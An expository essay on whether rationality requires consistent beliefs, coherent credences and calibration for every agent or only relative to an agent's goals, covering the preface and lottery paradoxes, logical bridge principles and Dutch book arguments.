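# Does rationality require consistency and calibration, or only relative to an agent's values?

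## What the dispute is about

Philosophers, economists and psychologists judge human thinking by several formal standards. These require that a person's beliefs not contradict one another, that degrees of confidence obey the rules of probability, that preferences not be circular, and that stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. The dispute is over whether these standards bind every rational agent or only an agent who has some goal that meeting them would serve, such as believing truths or avoiding losses.

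The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal might tell him to keep the belief about income taxes, an anarcho-capitalist might tell him to drop it, and someone with no politics would have no advice, but all three can see that the two beliefs conflict. Suppose a friend points this out and Ravi answers that he does not care. The dispute is about what mistake, if any, he is making.

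The beliefs cannot both be true, so Ravi has at least one false belief. He can cheerfully admit this, since everybody has false beliefs and these two have never lost him any money or sleep. But the friend made the stronger charge that Ravi is being irrational, and it is much less clear what would justify that charge if Ravi has no wish to be rational in the friend's sense.

### The standards themselves

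A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives an example of two inconsistent beliefs: someone thinks that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and also that she wrote fewer than four. Often the inconsistency involves more than two beliefs. A man may believe that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three.

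Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 for none to 1 for certainty, and credences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states these axioms for a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. No possibility gets a credence below 0, the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any claim equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim is true. If Ravi has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not, his credences are incoherent because they sum to 1.2 rather than 1.

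The axioms do not determine which number he should change. He could move to 0.6 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, or even 0.01 and 0.99. Subjective Bayesians would accept any of these pairs, because they hold that any coherent set of credences is a permissible starting point for learning from evidence.

Preferences have their own coherence conditions. If preferences are *transitive*, anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. If they are *acyclic*, they never form a cycle, so a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea violates both conditions. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2023) list the two separately in *Abstract rationality*. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but has no view on tea versus water, violates only transitivity.

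Calibration and accuracy depend on the world as well as on a person's credences. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims she gives a probability of 70% turn out true, and likewise for her other numbers. Calibration is therefore a property of a track record, not of a single forecast. Accuracy is the closeness of credences to the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so if it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain was more accurate than one of 0.6. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between credence and truth, averaged or summed over claims, with lower scores better. If it rains, Ravi's credence of 0.6 in rain is off by 0.4 and his credence of 0.6 in no rain is off by 0.6, and squaring and adding these errors gives 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. A well-calibrated forecaster can still have rather poor accuracy. For example, someone who announces a 30%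 chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on three days in ten, is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

Epistemologists use "coherence" for more than formal consistency. In *Coherence*, Worsnip contrasts formal clashes, which anyone can spot from the pattern of the attitudes alone, with failures of support. Believing that the cat has muddy paws fits better with believing that it has been outside than with believing that it hasn't, but this depends on what one knows about cats and on whether there is a tub of mud in the kitchen. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) argue that the formal notion is incomplete, because a set of random, unrelated beliefs contains no clash but hardly fits together. The dispute over whether everyone must be coherent mostly concerns the formal notion, as does Ravi's case.

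Worsnip also notes that writers use "incoherent" in two ways, and that this difference can settle the argument by accident. Some use it as a plain description of any credences that break the axioms, while others use it to mean "irrational in a certain way". Only the descriptive use leaves open whether Ravi's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are a failing.

### Fitting together and fitting the facts

Beliefs can be consistent and still false. A person can believe that the earth is flat, that the sun circles it and that ships sail off its edge without any of these beliefs contradicting another. Inconsistency guarantees only that at least one belief in a set is false, so someone with a thousand beliefs, 999 of them true, can still be inconsistent.

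Credences, similarly, can be coherent but inaccurate. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who imagines giving heads a probability of 0.90 and tails 0.10. These probabilities are coherent but badly wrong for an ordinary coin. Incoherent credences can also be more accurate than coherent ones. Suppose that, the day before it rains, one person has credence 0.95 in rain and 0.10 in no rain, which is incoherent, while another has coherent credences of 0.10 and 0.90. Their summed Brier scores are 0.0125 and 1.62, where lower is better. The incoherent person was far closer to the truth, but it does not follow that her incoherence helped.

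The standards are partly connected, however, because incoherence alone can make someone miscalibrated. Suppose Ravi repeats his 0.6 and 0.6 every day for a hundred days. He will have made two hundred claims at 60%, and exactly half of them will have come true, whatever the weather did.

Philosophers have long had names for the two kinds of test, taken from two theories of truth: coherence, on which beliefs are true if they fit with other beliefs, and correspondence, on which they are true if they fit the facts. Dunwoody discusses the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's claim that researchers on human judgment reached opposite verdicts because they used different tests, often without saying so. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky mostly checked people's answers against logic and probability theory and found systematic error. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues checked how well simple rules of thumb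 predict things in real environments and found a good deal of competence. Dunwoody points out that Hammond's division is a little too neat, since Kahneman and Tversky's tradition also produced much of the research on calibration.

Work on base rates shows how much the choice matters. A base rate is how common something is overall, before considering any information about the particular case. In a well-known 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky asked people how likely it was that a person described to them was an engineer or a lawyer. Changing the stated mix of engineers and lawyers hardly changed the answers, though by the rules of probability it should have. Dunwoody, Goodie and Mahan (2005) had people learn from experience instead of giving them a word problem. Subjects earned a point each time they correctly predicted which of two events would occur, and they could use the base rate or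 a cue. Both were equally useful over the long run, but for some subjects the base rate kept shifting while the cue's reliability held steady, and for others it was the reverse. After 200 practice trials, subjects who had experienced shifting base rates followed them 37% of the time, and those who had experienced stable ones followed them 56% of the time.

In a further study, one source of information paid 10% better than the other. Subjects followed the base rate 69% of the time when it was erratic but paid better, and only 26% when it was steady but paid worse. So people who seem to do very badly on word problems were quite sensitive to base rates when they could learn what using them was worth. But similar experience did not bring answers to a related set of word problems any closer to the rules of probability. Adam and Reyna (2005), in a study Dunwoody also describes, found a similar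 pattern among health experts, who could estimate some risks of sexually transmitted infection quite accurately while making large coherence errors.

Dunwoody wants to add a third test, which is whether a judgment helps the person making it reach their goals. Ravi would presumably prefer that one.

### Reasons for belief, and what they depend on

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Epistemic rationality concerns belief and its relation to evidence and truth. The two can conflict. Worsnip's *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals* describes someone who gets good evidence that he may soon lose his job, but whose anxiety disorder would get much worse if he believed it. The anxiety is a practical reason to avoid the belief, but it has no bearing on whether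 he will lose his job, and mentioning it would baffle anyone who asked what reason there was to think he will.

Requirements also differ in whether they depend on what an agent wants. "Leave by eight" applies to someone who wants to catch the quarter-past train, and stops applying if he decides to stay at home. "Do not torture people for fun" seems to apply to everyone, including people who would enjoy it. A requirement that binds an agent whatever the agent wants is called categorical. The dispute is over whether epistemic requirements are categorical and instrumental ones are not. Perhaps "believe what the evidence supports" is like the advice about the train, and depends on an unstated goal of having true beliefs.

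People who reject that suggestion may still disagree about the alternative. *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010) distinguishes two categorical views. On the first, rational belief is still a matter of reaching a goal, such as truth, but the goal sets the standard whether or not the believer wants to reach it. On the second, the standard for rational belief does not depend on any goal.

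Ordinary opinion seems to lean towards the categorical side, up to a point. Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, ran two surveys using cases modelled on one by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in which he has no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed but comes across strong evidence that Russell was. Participants generally agreed that a person in that position has reason to believe it. But a significant number had trouble accepting that the belief would serve nothing the person wants, so some may have agreed because they suspected that the truth would prove useful after all. The cases also concern indifference to evidence, whereas Ravi is indifferent to a conflict among his own beliefs, and a person could have one kind of indifference without the other.

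### Three questions in one

When Ravi shrugs, his friend might press him on what the standard requires, how widely it applies, or why he should meet it. People arguing about rationality often switch between these questions.

One can work out the content while leaving the other two open. Dietrich and colleagues define a theory of rationality as just the set of combinations of attitudes that it counts as rational. They list seven sample conditions, including transitivity, and set aside the question of whether these really are requirements of rationality. Similarly, one can prove that Ravi's 0.6 and 0.6 break the axioms of probability without showing that he should care.

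Reach concerns whom the standard applies to. *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* denies that a person must be bound by epistemic norms to have justified beliefs. If that is right, we can judge whether a belief meets a standard without deciding whether the believer is obliged to meet it. Similarly, a stranger's humming can be off-key even if he was not trying to sing.

A standard can apply to someone who has no good reason to follow it. Victorian etiquette, for example, applied to a dinner guest who thought it silly, and he could still ask why he should follow it. Morality seems different, at least on a widely held view described in *Reasons and Rationality*, which holds that being morally required to keep a promise just is having a certain kind of reason to keep it. Philosophers disagree about whether coherence is more like morality or etiquette in this respect. John Broome,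 as Daoust (2020) reports, is convinced that people ought to meet coherence requirements but cannot find a satisfactory argument that they ought to, while Niko Kolodny argues that there is no reason to be consistent as such.

Confusing the questions makes arguments look stronger than they are. If incoherent people lose money, anyone who wants to keep their money has a reason to be coherent. That includes nearly everyone, but only because of what people happen to want. The opposite mistake is just as common. If Ravi really has no goal that consistency serves, he may have no practical reason to make his beliefs consistent, but it doesn't follow that they are consistent or that nobody may call them irrational.

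### The main positions

On the strictest view, rationality requires coherence of everyone, so Ravi's indifference is irrelevant. Many who hold this view treat coherence as a matter of structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together rather than how well they fit reasons or evidence.

Others see the standards as means to a goal. Epistemic instrumentalists hold that people have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so serves certain goals. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, for instance, holds that epistemic norms have authority because following them is useful in many ways. If this view is extended to consistency, Ravi has gone wrong only if the clash gets in the way of something he wants or needs, which it may do without his noticing.

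Coherence can also be seen as one good among several, which others, such as accuracy or fit with the evidence, can outweigh. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, those who treat accuracy as the only fundamental virtue of credences must either deny that coherence is a virtue or show that its value comes from accuracy.

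Relativists about good reasoning go further and doubt that a single standard applies to both Ravi and his friend. On one version of this view, which the philosopher Stephen Stich calls normative cognitive pluralism, very different ways of reasoning can be equally good. A relativist could still tell Ravi that he reasons badly, but would have to say by whose standard.

The answer can differ from one standard to another. For example, one could think that contradictory beliefs are a fault in anyone, that calibration matters only to people who make forecasts, and that circular preferences are harmless until someone offers trades that exploit them.

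## Whether it is always irrational to hold inconsistent beliefs

Ravi's beliefs about tax seem to break the simple rule that it should be possible for all of a person's beliefs at any one time to be true together. The rule is harder to defend for people with a great many beliefs, because some of these people seem to break it knowingly and for good reasons.

### What the rule requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* distinguishes consistency from closure, the requirement to believe everything that one's beliefs logically imply. Someone who believed every claim would satisfy closure but contradict herself on every subject. Beliefs can also be consistent but fall far short of closure, as when someone believes the axioms of arithmetic but has never thought about any theorems.

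Closure leads to consistency if we assume that nobody should both believe and disbelieve the same claim, and that disbelieving a claim amounts to believing its negation. For example, the man who overcooked the eggs has beliefs about himself and about great cooks that imply he did not overcook them. Closure requires him to believe this, so he would both believe and disbelieve that he overcooked them.

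The most direct argument for consistency is that people ought to believe only what is true, and inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. But a false belief can be rational when the evidence is misleading, so believing something false is not always irrational. The argument therefore shows that inconsistent beliefs are not ideal, but not that they are irrational.

### The preface and the lottery

Authors often thank colleagues for help and admit that errors surely remain. Makinson (1965) turned this habit into a puzzle in *The Paradox of the Preface*. Suppose a historian has finished a carefully researched book.

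1. She rationally believes each claim in the book, because she has checked it.
2. She rationally believes that at least one claim in the book is false, because readers found mistakes in her earlier books.
3. These beliefs cannot all be true, and she knows it.
4. It is never rational to hold beliefs that one knows to be inconsistent.

Each statement is plausible, but they cannot all be right. The historian never believes that the whole book is correct. *Logic of the preface paradox* (Jacquette, 2008) describes a different author, who thinks it highly probable both that everything in the book is true and that the book contains errors. That author's credences are incoherent because they sum to more than 1, whereas the historian's can be coherent.

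Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the probability that at least one is false is about 95.1%. If the historian believes whatever is at least 95% likely, she believes each of the 300 claims and also believes that at least one of them is false.

She could restore consistency by cutting two claims. The probability of an error would fall just below 95%, so she would no longer believe that there is one. But the expected number of errors would only fall from 3 to 2.98, so her view of history would barely improve.

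The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is a little older. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, quotes Kyburg's version, in which a fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. It runs as follows:

1. It is rational to believe anything that is probable enough, even if it is not certain.
2. Ticket 1 has a 0.999999 probability of losing, so it is rational to believe that it will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket.
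3. If it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction, that is, the single claim that both are true.
4. By repeated conjunction, it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose.
5. It is also rational to believe that one ticket will win, so by conjunction it is rational to believe a contradiction.

In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven describes the lottery paradox as a clash between three principles: the probability threshold, the conjunction principle, and the principle that believing an explicit contradiction is never rational. Very few philosophers would give up the third, but philosophers are far from agreeing on which of the other two to drop.

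### Which premise to give up

Kyburg rejected the principle that someone who rationally believes each of several claims should also believe their conjunction. Without it, no one has to believe the contradiction that every ticket will lose and one will win. But the beliefs that each ticket will lose are still, taken together, inconsistent with the belief that one will win, so anyone who accepts his solution must also give up the consistency requirement.

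Conjunction fails because small risks of error add up. Makinson suggests using it sparingly, as a "lossy" rule, like compressing a digital photograph. The probability that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that its parts are false. If the historian combines five claims, each with a 1% risk of error, she knows that the result is at least 95% likely. If she combines a hundred, the risks sum to 100%, and the rule no longer guarantees any probability above zero.

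This also helps with the standard worry that inconsistent beliefs seem to commit a person to believing everything, however absurd. As Johnston (2022) explains in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, any claim follows from an inconsistent set of premises in classical logic. But to derive an arbitrary claim from her beliefs about the book, the historian would have to use all 300 claims together with her belief that one is false, and someone who conjoins sparingly would never combine that many beliefs.

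None of this justifies Ravi's beliefs, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be more than 50% likely. More generally, if a person has coherent credences and believes only what is at least 95% likely, any inconsistent set of her beliefs must have at least twenty members, because their risks of error have to add up to at least 1. Nor does it justify Carlos's beliefs in an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, which Johnston discusses. Carlos has failed his driving test twice and believes, on good evidence, that he will fail again, but he also believes that he will not fail, because the thought of failing is painful.

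Makinson's answer in 1965 was more cautious than Kyburg's. He suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not, and accepted the "perhaps unwelcome" result that the author must change something. It is hard to see what that should be. If the historian drops her belief that the book contains an error, she gives up something that is 95% likely to be true. If she suspends judgement on every claim, she avoids about three false beliefs but loses about 297 true ones. To be 95% sure that no error remained, she would have to cut the book to five claims.

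By 2012 Makinson was willing to let the author keep such beliefs. In his view, the author should continue rechecking the book while the effort is worthwhile. After that, the author may tolerate the inconsistency if it takes a large number of beliefs to produce it and removing it would have serious drawbacks. Makinson admits there is no exact number at which this becomes acceptable.

Another option is to drop the probability threshold. In a chapter of the volume Douven edited, Dana Nelkin argues that it is never rational to believe something solely because it has a high statistical probability. On her view, she can rationally believe that she will be in Munich next month, because she has made plans and booked a flight. She cannot rationally believe that her lottery ticket will lose, even though the ticket is less likely to win than her trip is to fall through. She reasons that statistics alone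 do not let a person suppose any causal or explanatory link between their belief and the fact that would make it true.

Others have tried to keep high probability as a good but defeasible reason for belief by adding formal conditions that rule out lottery cases. In *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Williamson (2006) argue that a broad class of these repairs amounts to making probability 1 the sufficient condition for rational acceptance. Kyburg had already objected that demanding certainty would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

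Nelkin's proposal handles the lottery paradox better than the preface paradox. The historian's 300 claims rest on documents rather than statistics, so she can go on believing them. Her belief that one of them is false arguably rests on statistics about her past mistakes, so perhaps she should drop it. Her beliefs would then be consistent, but she would be 95% confident that her book contains an error without believing that it does, which is rather odd.

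One could instead argue that she is merely confident of each claim, rather than believing it outright, and hopes that all of them are true. But she would defend any of the claims if challenged and rely on it in her next book. Most people's ordinary beliefs are no better supported, so if she doesn't believe her claims, it is unclear whether anybody believes very much.

Some philosophers accept something close to that conclusion and do without outright belief. On their view, the historian has a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.049 that all of them are true. This removes the puzzle, but it also replaces the consistency requirement with a requirement that credences be coherent. That requirement needs its own defence, such as the argument that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate.

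### A hundred letters

People who disagree about the preface may not mean the same thing by "belief". Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, makes this point before arguing that beliefs can be rational even when the believer knows them to be inconsistent. He distinguishes three notions:

- **High confidence.** To believe something is to be sufficiently confident of it. With a threshold of 95%, the historian is a counterexample to the consistency requirement. With any higher threshold short of certainty, a careful enough author with a long enough book would be one.
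- **Best guess.** Suppose Venus Williams has a 40% chance of winning a tournament and nobody else has more than 10%. Asked who will win, one can say "I think Venus will", and asked whether Venus will win, one can say "I think not". These answers conflict, but no single question calls for both, so on this notion there are no counterexamples.
- **Strong belief.** This is the state that makes it reasonable to be upset that something has happened, rather than merely to fear that it has.

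Strong belief takes more than high confidence. Suppose Aunt Agnes writes that she saw Uncle Vic attack a prison guard. Blaming Vic would be reasonable. Suppose instead that all but one of the many prisoners in the yard joined the attack, and Vic was in the yard. With enough prisoners, his guilt is more probable than Agnes's report made it, but most philosophers who discuss such cases think blaming him would be unreasonable.

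Littlejohn's main case concerns strong belief. Someone receives a hundred letters from trusted relatives, each reporting a different death, and is 95% confident that each is correct. She should expect about five of the letters to be wrong, but only a sceptic would tell her to believe none of them. A reliable source then tells her that exactly one letter is wrong. If she believes the source and all the letters, her beliefs are inconsistent and she knows it. Yet her confidence in each letter should rise from 95% to 99%. A defender of consistency has to say that she could believe all hundred letters when she expected five mistakes, but not now that she knows there is only one.

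It matters that she learns of the mistake from a person, because if she had inferred it from statistics alone, someone like Nelkin could argue that she shouldn't believe there was one.

Martin Smith defends a theory that implies she should stop. On his view, evidence justifies a belief only if the belief's falsity would need a special explanation. We therefore should not believe that a lottery ticket will lose, since nobody needs a special explanation of why a particular ticket won. The theory also implies that rational beliefs are consistent. Smith could say that the news about the letters makes them like lottery tickets, because one of them is wrong and it could just as easily be any of them. But then reassuring news would oblige her to stop believing in all hundred deaths, even though ninety-nine of them happened.

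Smith also draws an analogy with a legal case in which a hundred people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and exactly one of them paid. Smith thinks convicting all hundred would amount to deliberately convicting an innocent person, even though nobody knows which one. Likewise, believing all hundred letters would amount to deliberately believing a falsehood.

Littlejohn replies that knowing that some letter is wrong is very different from knowing that a particular letter is wrong. In believing each letter, she accepts a small risk of error, but she never believes something she knows to be false. This reply assumes that we should assess beliefs one at a time. Someone who thinks that a whole body of belief can be irrational, as Makinson did in 1965, need not accept that assumption. But they then have to explain why the whole gets worse when every belief in it becomes more likely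 to be true.

### From logic to reasoning

The consistency requirement is harder to defend if, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued, logic is not the theory of good reasoning. Logic is about which claims follow from which, while a theory of reasoning is about which beliefs to adopt, keep or drop. Suppose a woman believes that it is raining and that if it is raining the match is off. These beliefs imply that the match is off, but if she can see the players walking onto the pitch, she should give up one of them rather than draw the conclusion.

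Harman had other objections to closure. A man who believes that he is wearing blue socks would waste his time by also forming the belief that he is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly. And some claims follow from the axioms of arithmetic only by proofs too long for anyone to complete. Checking for consistency can be just as impractical.

Philosophers who think logic constrains belief have proposed bridge principles, which connect facts about what follows from what to norms for believing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John MacFarlane classified these principles in three ways. A principle can concern what a person ought to believe, may believe, or has some reason to believe. It can be about believing the conclusion or only about not disbelieving it. And it can apply to the conclusion alone, to the premises and conclusion separately, or to the combination of attitudes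 toward them. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles.

Closure is one of the most demanding principles. A less demanding one forbids believing the premises of a valid argument while disbelieving its conclusion. The woman watching the players can comply by giving up a premise, so this principle avoids Harman's first objection. But the historian still violates it, because she believes each of her 300 claims and disbelieves their conjunction. MacFarlane accepts this and concludes that her obligations really conflict, so she will do something wrong whatever she believes. Under a weaker principle, she would have only some reason to avoid this combination of beliefs, and the evidence of her past mistakes could outweigh it.

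According to Hartry Field's bridge principle, if a conclusion follows from *n* premises, a person's credence in the conclusion should be at least the sum of her credences in the premises, minus (*n* − 1). For two premises with credences of 0.99, the minimum is 1.98 − 1 = 0.98, which is a serious constraint. For the historian's 300 claims, each with the same credence, the minimum is 297 − 299 = −2, which is no constraint because credences can't be below 0. The principle therefore explains why we can rely on short arguments without having to believe that long books are free of errors. The obvious worry is that it mostly repeats what probability theory already requires.

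Bridge principles also depend on which logic is correct. Dialetheists think that some contradictions are true, a standard example being the sentence "This sentence is false", and if they are right, people should sometimes have inconsistent beliefs. Intuitionists reject the classical rule for inferring a claim from the denial of its negation, so they disagree with classical logicians about what a person's beliefs imply. Hartry Field thinks that we choose a logic by how well its norms serve our goals in forming beliefs, and that there may be no fact about which one serves them best. On that view, logical requirements are less universal than they seem, although Ravi's beliefs would still violate them under any widely accepted logic.

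### When evidence about rationality misleads

Evidence can also mislead people about what rationality requires. Claire Field's *Anti-Exceptionalism About Requirements of Epistemic Rationality* (2020) describes a student taking her first logic course. Suppose that rationality forbids believing contradictions. The student's instructor is a keen dialetheist, someone who thinks some contradictions are true, and teaches her the best arguments for dialetheism and some feeble objections. She can't refute the arguments, and comes to believe that rationality sometimes requires believing a contradiction. Should she now believe a contradiction?

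In some cases, an agent seems to face three requirements that she cannot satisfy together. She should believe what her evidence supports, avoid contradictory beliefs, and hold the beliefs she thinks she ought to hold. Philosophers call the last requirement the Enkratic Principle.

Some philosophers deny that the case is possible. Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies hold that everyone always has justification for the truth about what rationality requires, and that misleading evidence cannot defeat it. This is hard to believe when a beginner is listening to an expert. Darren Bradley holds that evidence against a rule can stop the rule from applying, so perhaps the student should believe a contradiction. But then the ban on contradictions would not be universal, and Field worries that almost any belief could be required of someone with strange enough evidence. She prefers to say that the student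 would break the rule but have an excuse.

In *Embracing Incoherence*, Field defends a view she calls Incoherentism, which gives up the Enkratic Principle. On this view, the student should believe that she sometimes ought to believe contradictions, but she still should not believe any. This makes her incoherent but not necessarily inconsistent, because a claim can be true even when she ought not to believe it. For example, if it has just started to rain and every forecast was for sun, "It is raining" and "I ought not to believe that it is raining" can both be true. On the rival view, Dilemmism, all three requirements hold, and the student will break one of them whatever she does.

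Field claims that one advantage of Incoherentism is that it gives the student a clear instruction. But it can do this only because it drops the Enkratic Principle, and a dilemmist who dropped that principle would find no dilemma here either. The disagreement is over whether the Enkratic Principle is a requirement of rationality, and the student's getting a clearer instruction without it does not settle whether it is.

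Field also argues that incoherence can be good for people. In Field's example, Billy and Sanjay each spend a night reading conspiracy theories and end up with a coherent set of absurd beliefs. In the morning they read a BBC report that conflicts with those beliefs. Billy dismisses the report and stays coherent, while Sanjay believes it, becomes incoherent and is puzzled. Sanjay is clearly better off, because his puzzlement may lead him to investigate. But he will investigate only if he takes the conflict as a sign that something is wrong, and Field does not say that he should stay incoherent. The example is a good argument against restoring coherence too quickly, but a dilemmist can agree with that.

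A third student, Anna, is closer to the disputed case. She finds the arguments for a false theory of rationality convincing and believes it, but can't bring herself to follow it because that seems so counterintuitive. Field thinks she is more rational than her classmate Andy, who ignores the arguments and calls the theory silly. That seems right, but it is less clear that Anna should believe the theory. If following it strikes her as absurd, that is some evidence against it, so perhaps she should be unsure whether it is true.

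Incoherentism is most plausible when the misleading evidence supports a general philosophical theory and the person's everyday habits are reliable. David Hume could wonder during the day whether past experience gives us any reason to expect the future to resemble it, and play billiards in the evening without worrying about what the balls would do. Incoherentism is less plausible when the evidence concerns the person's own reasoning. Field describes someone who has correctly proved some theorems and then learns of a small chance that somebody spiked her coffee with a drug that ruins reasoning. If the chance were large, she would be reckless to remain certain of the theorems, even though her proofs are good. Dilemmism seems to describe her position better, since she has good reason both to trust her proofs and to doubt them.

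## The argument that incoherent agents lose by their own standards

The historian can escape her puzzle by replacing her beliefs with coherent credences, but Ravi could still ask what is wrong with incoherent ones. The best-known answer is that they would lead him to accept bets on which he is certain to lose money. Ravi does not care about coherence, but he presumably cares about money, so he would be failing by his own standards. This style of argument judges attitudes by the choices they lead to, which *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) compares to knowing a corrupt tree by its fruit.

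### Two tickets on the rain

Ravi has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. A bookmaker offers him a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. A 60% chance of a dollar seems to be worth 60 cents, so he buys the ticket at that price. For the same reason, he pays another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not rain. He has spent $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he gets back $1.00 and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

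A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. If Ravi's credences were too low, say 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from him instead. Ravi would collect 80 cents and pay out $1.

Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a Dutch book against anyone whose betting prices break any of the probability axioms. Suppose a woman has credence 0.3 that Red will win a race, 0.3 that Blue will win, and 0.5 that one or the other will. The bookmaker sells her a $1 ticket on each horse for 30 cents, and buys from her a $1 ticket on "Red or Blue" for 50 cents. She is now 10 cents down and can't make it up. If either horse wins, she has to hand over the dollar she collects, and if neither wins, no ticket pays.

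In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse, that if a person's betting prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument depends on this result, because incoherent people could hardly blame guaranteed losses on their incoherence if coherent people were just as exposed to them.

### What the Dutch book assumes

The theorem is about betting prices. To get from there to a criticism of Ravi, we need something like the following premises:

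1. Ravi is willing to bet at prices that match his credences.
2. If he is willing to buy each ticket on its own, he is willing to buy both.
3. He cares about the money he would lose.
4. It is irrational to have credences that leave one open to a sure loss.

Premise 1 is false of many people. Ravi can refuse to bet. Ramsey noticed that people may not want to bother with trivial sums, and large bets can cause enough anxiety to outweigh the prize. Some philosophers therefore imagine a forced bet, in which Ravi must announce prices and his opponent decides who buys and who sells. That would give him a good reason to announce coherent prices, but he could do so without changing his credences.

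Sometimes the price he announces should differ from his credence. Suppose he has to price a ticket that pays $1 if a long formula is true. He knows the formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but he has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. But if he announces a price of 50 cents, an opponent who has worked out the answer is certain to take 50 cents from him, while a price of $0 or $1 gives him a chance of losing nothing.

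Brian Hedden has pointed out the further problem that premise 1 already assumes a good deal of coherence. If Ravi pays 60 cents for the rain ticket, he gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 cents if it does not. Weighting these results by his two credences gives 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents, so he should turn the ticket down. By this calculation, he would pay at most 50 cents for either ticket, and if he bought both at that price, he would get his dollar back. Sixty cents is a fair price for the rain ticket only if his credence in no rain is 0.4, but it is 0.6.

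Premise 2 fails for anyone who values two things together differently from the sum of their separate values. The encyclopedia describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might happily risk $2 for a chance to win enough to buy a newspaper for the ride, and he might like two such bets equally, but he won't take both because he could lose his bus fare and have to walk home. Ravi's 60 cents matter less to him than the fare does to this man, but once he has the rain ticket, he could notice that the two tickets together will pay exactly $1 and refuse to give more than 40 cents for the other.

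Almost everyone cares about money, so premise 3 seems safer. If Ravi did not, the bookmaker could use something else he values, provided that it comes in small amounts and that its value to him adds up. But the argument would still depend on what Ravi values. If he enjoyed the bookmaker's company enough to pay 20 cents for it, he would have no complaint about the bets.

Premise 4 is the hardest to defend if the problem is supposed to be the loss itself. Few people meet a bookmaker who knows their credences, and Alan Hájek has pointed out that a generous one could take the other side of both bets and guarantee Ravi a profit of 20 cents. As practical advice, the argument applies to people who will bet at prices that match their credences, add up the values of their bets, want what is at stake and expect to meet an opponent who is trying to win. Some professional traders fit this description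 fairly well, but Ravi does not.

### Lewis's reply

The philosopher David Lewis (1999), in *Why conditionalize?*, a 1972 course handout, granted that there are few crooked bookmakers and that anyone can refuse to deal with them, but he thought this was beside the point. In his view, someone open to a Dutch book holds "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". Ravi's two tickets together pay $1 for certain, so he should value the pair at $1. But he values each at 60 cents, which makes $1.20, and these valuations conflict whether or not a bookmaker exploits them.

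Ramsey had similarly thought that if a person's attitudes broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on how someone offered them the options, which would be absurd. In Hedden's calculation, for example, Ravi values the same rain ticket at 60 cents if he thinks only about the prize, but at 50 cents if he thinks about what he stands to gain and lose.

This reading has the advantage of distinguishing Ravi's loss from losing money to someone who knows more, which happens often and need not be irrational. The bookmaker who sells Ravi the tickets needs no information about the weather, and Ravi could discover the problem himself, without new evidence, by comparing his own valuations.

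But Lewis's reply assumes that the conflict is bad. He called it irrational whether or not it carries any risk, which is the claim Ravi wanted an argument for. If Ravi need not mind holding two contradictory beliefs about tax, he need not mind valuing a pair of tickets in two conflicting ways. Without appealing to the loss, we can't tell him that he is failing by his own standards, unless one of them is to avoid such conflicts. A person who defines rationality as winning would have even less reason to worry about a conflict that never leads to a loss.

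The reply also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who is only 90% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem breaks a strong version of the axioms, which requires certainty about all necessary truths, but she need not have two opinions about anything. Ravi contradicts himself about the pair of tickets only if he accepts that the pair is worth the sum of the two tickets' values, which is premise 2 again.

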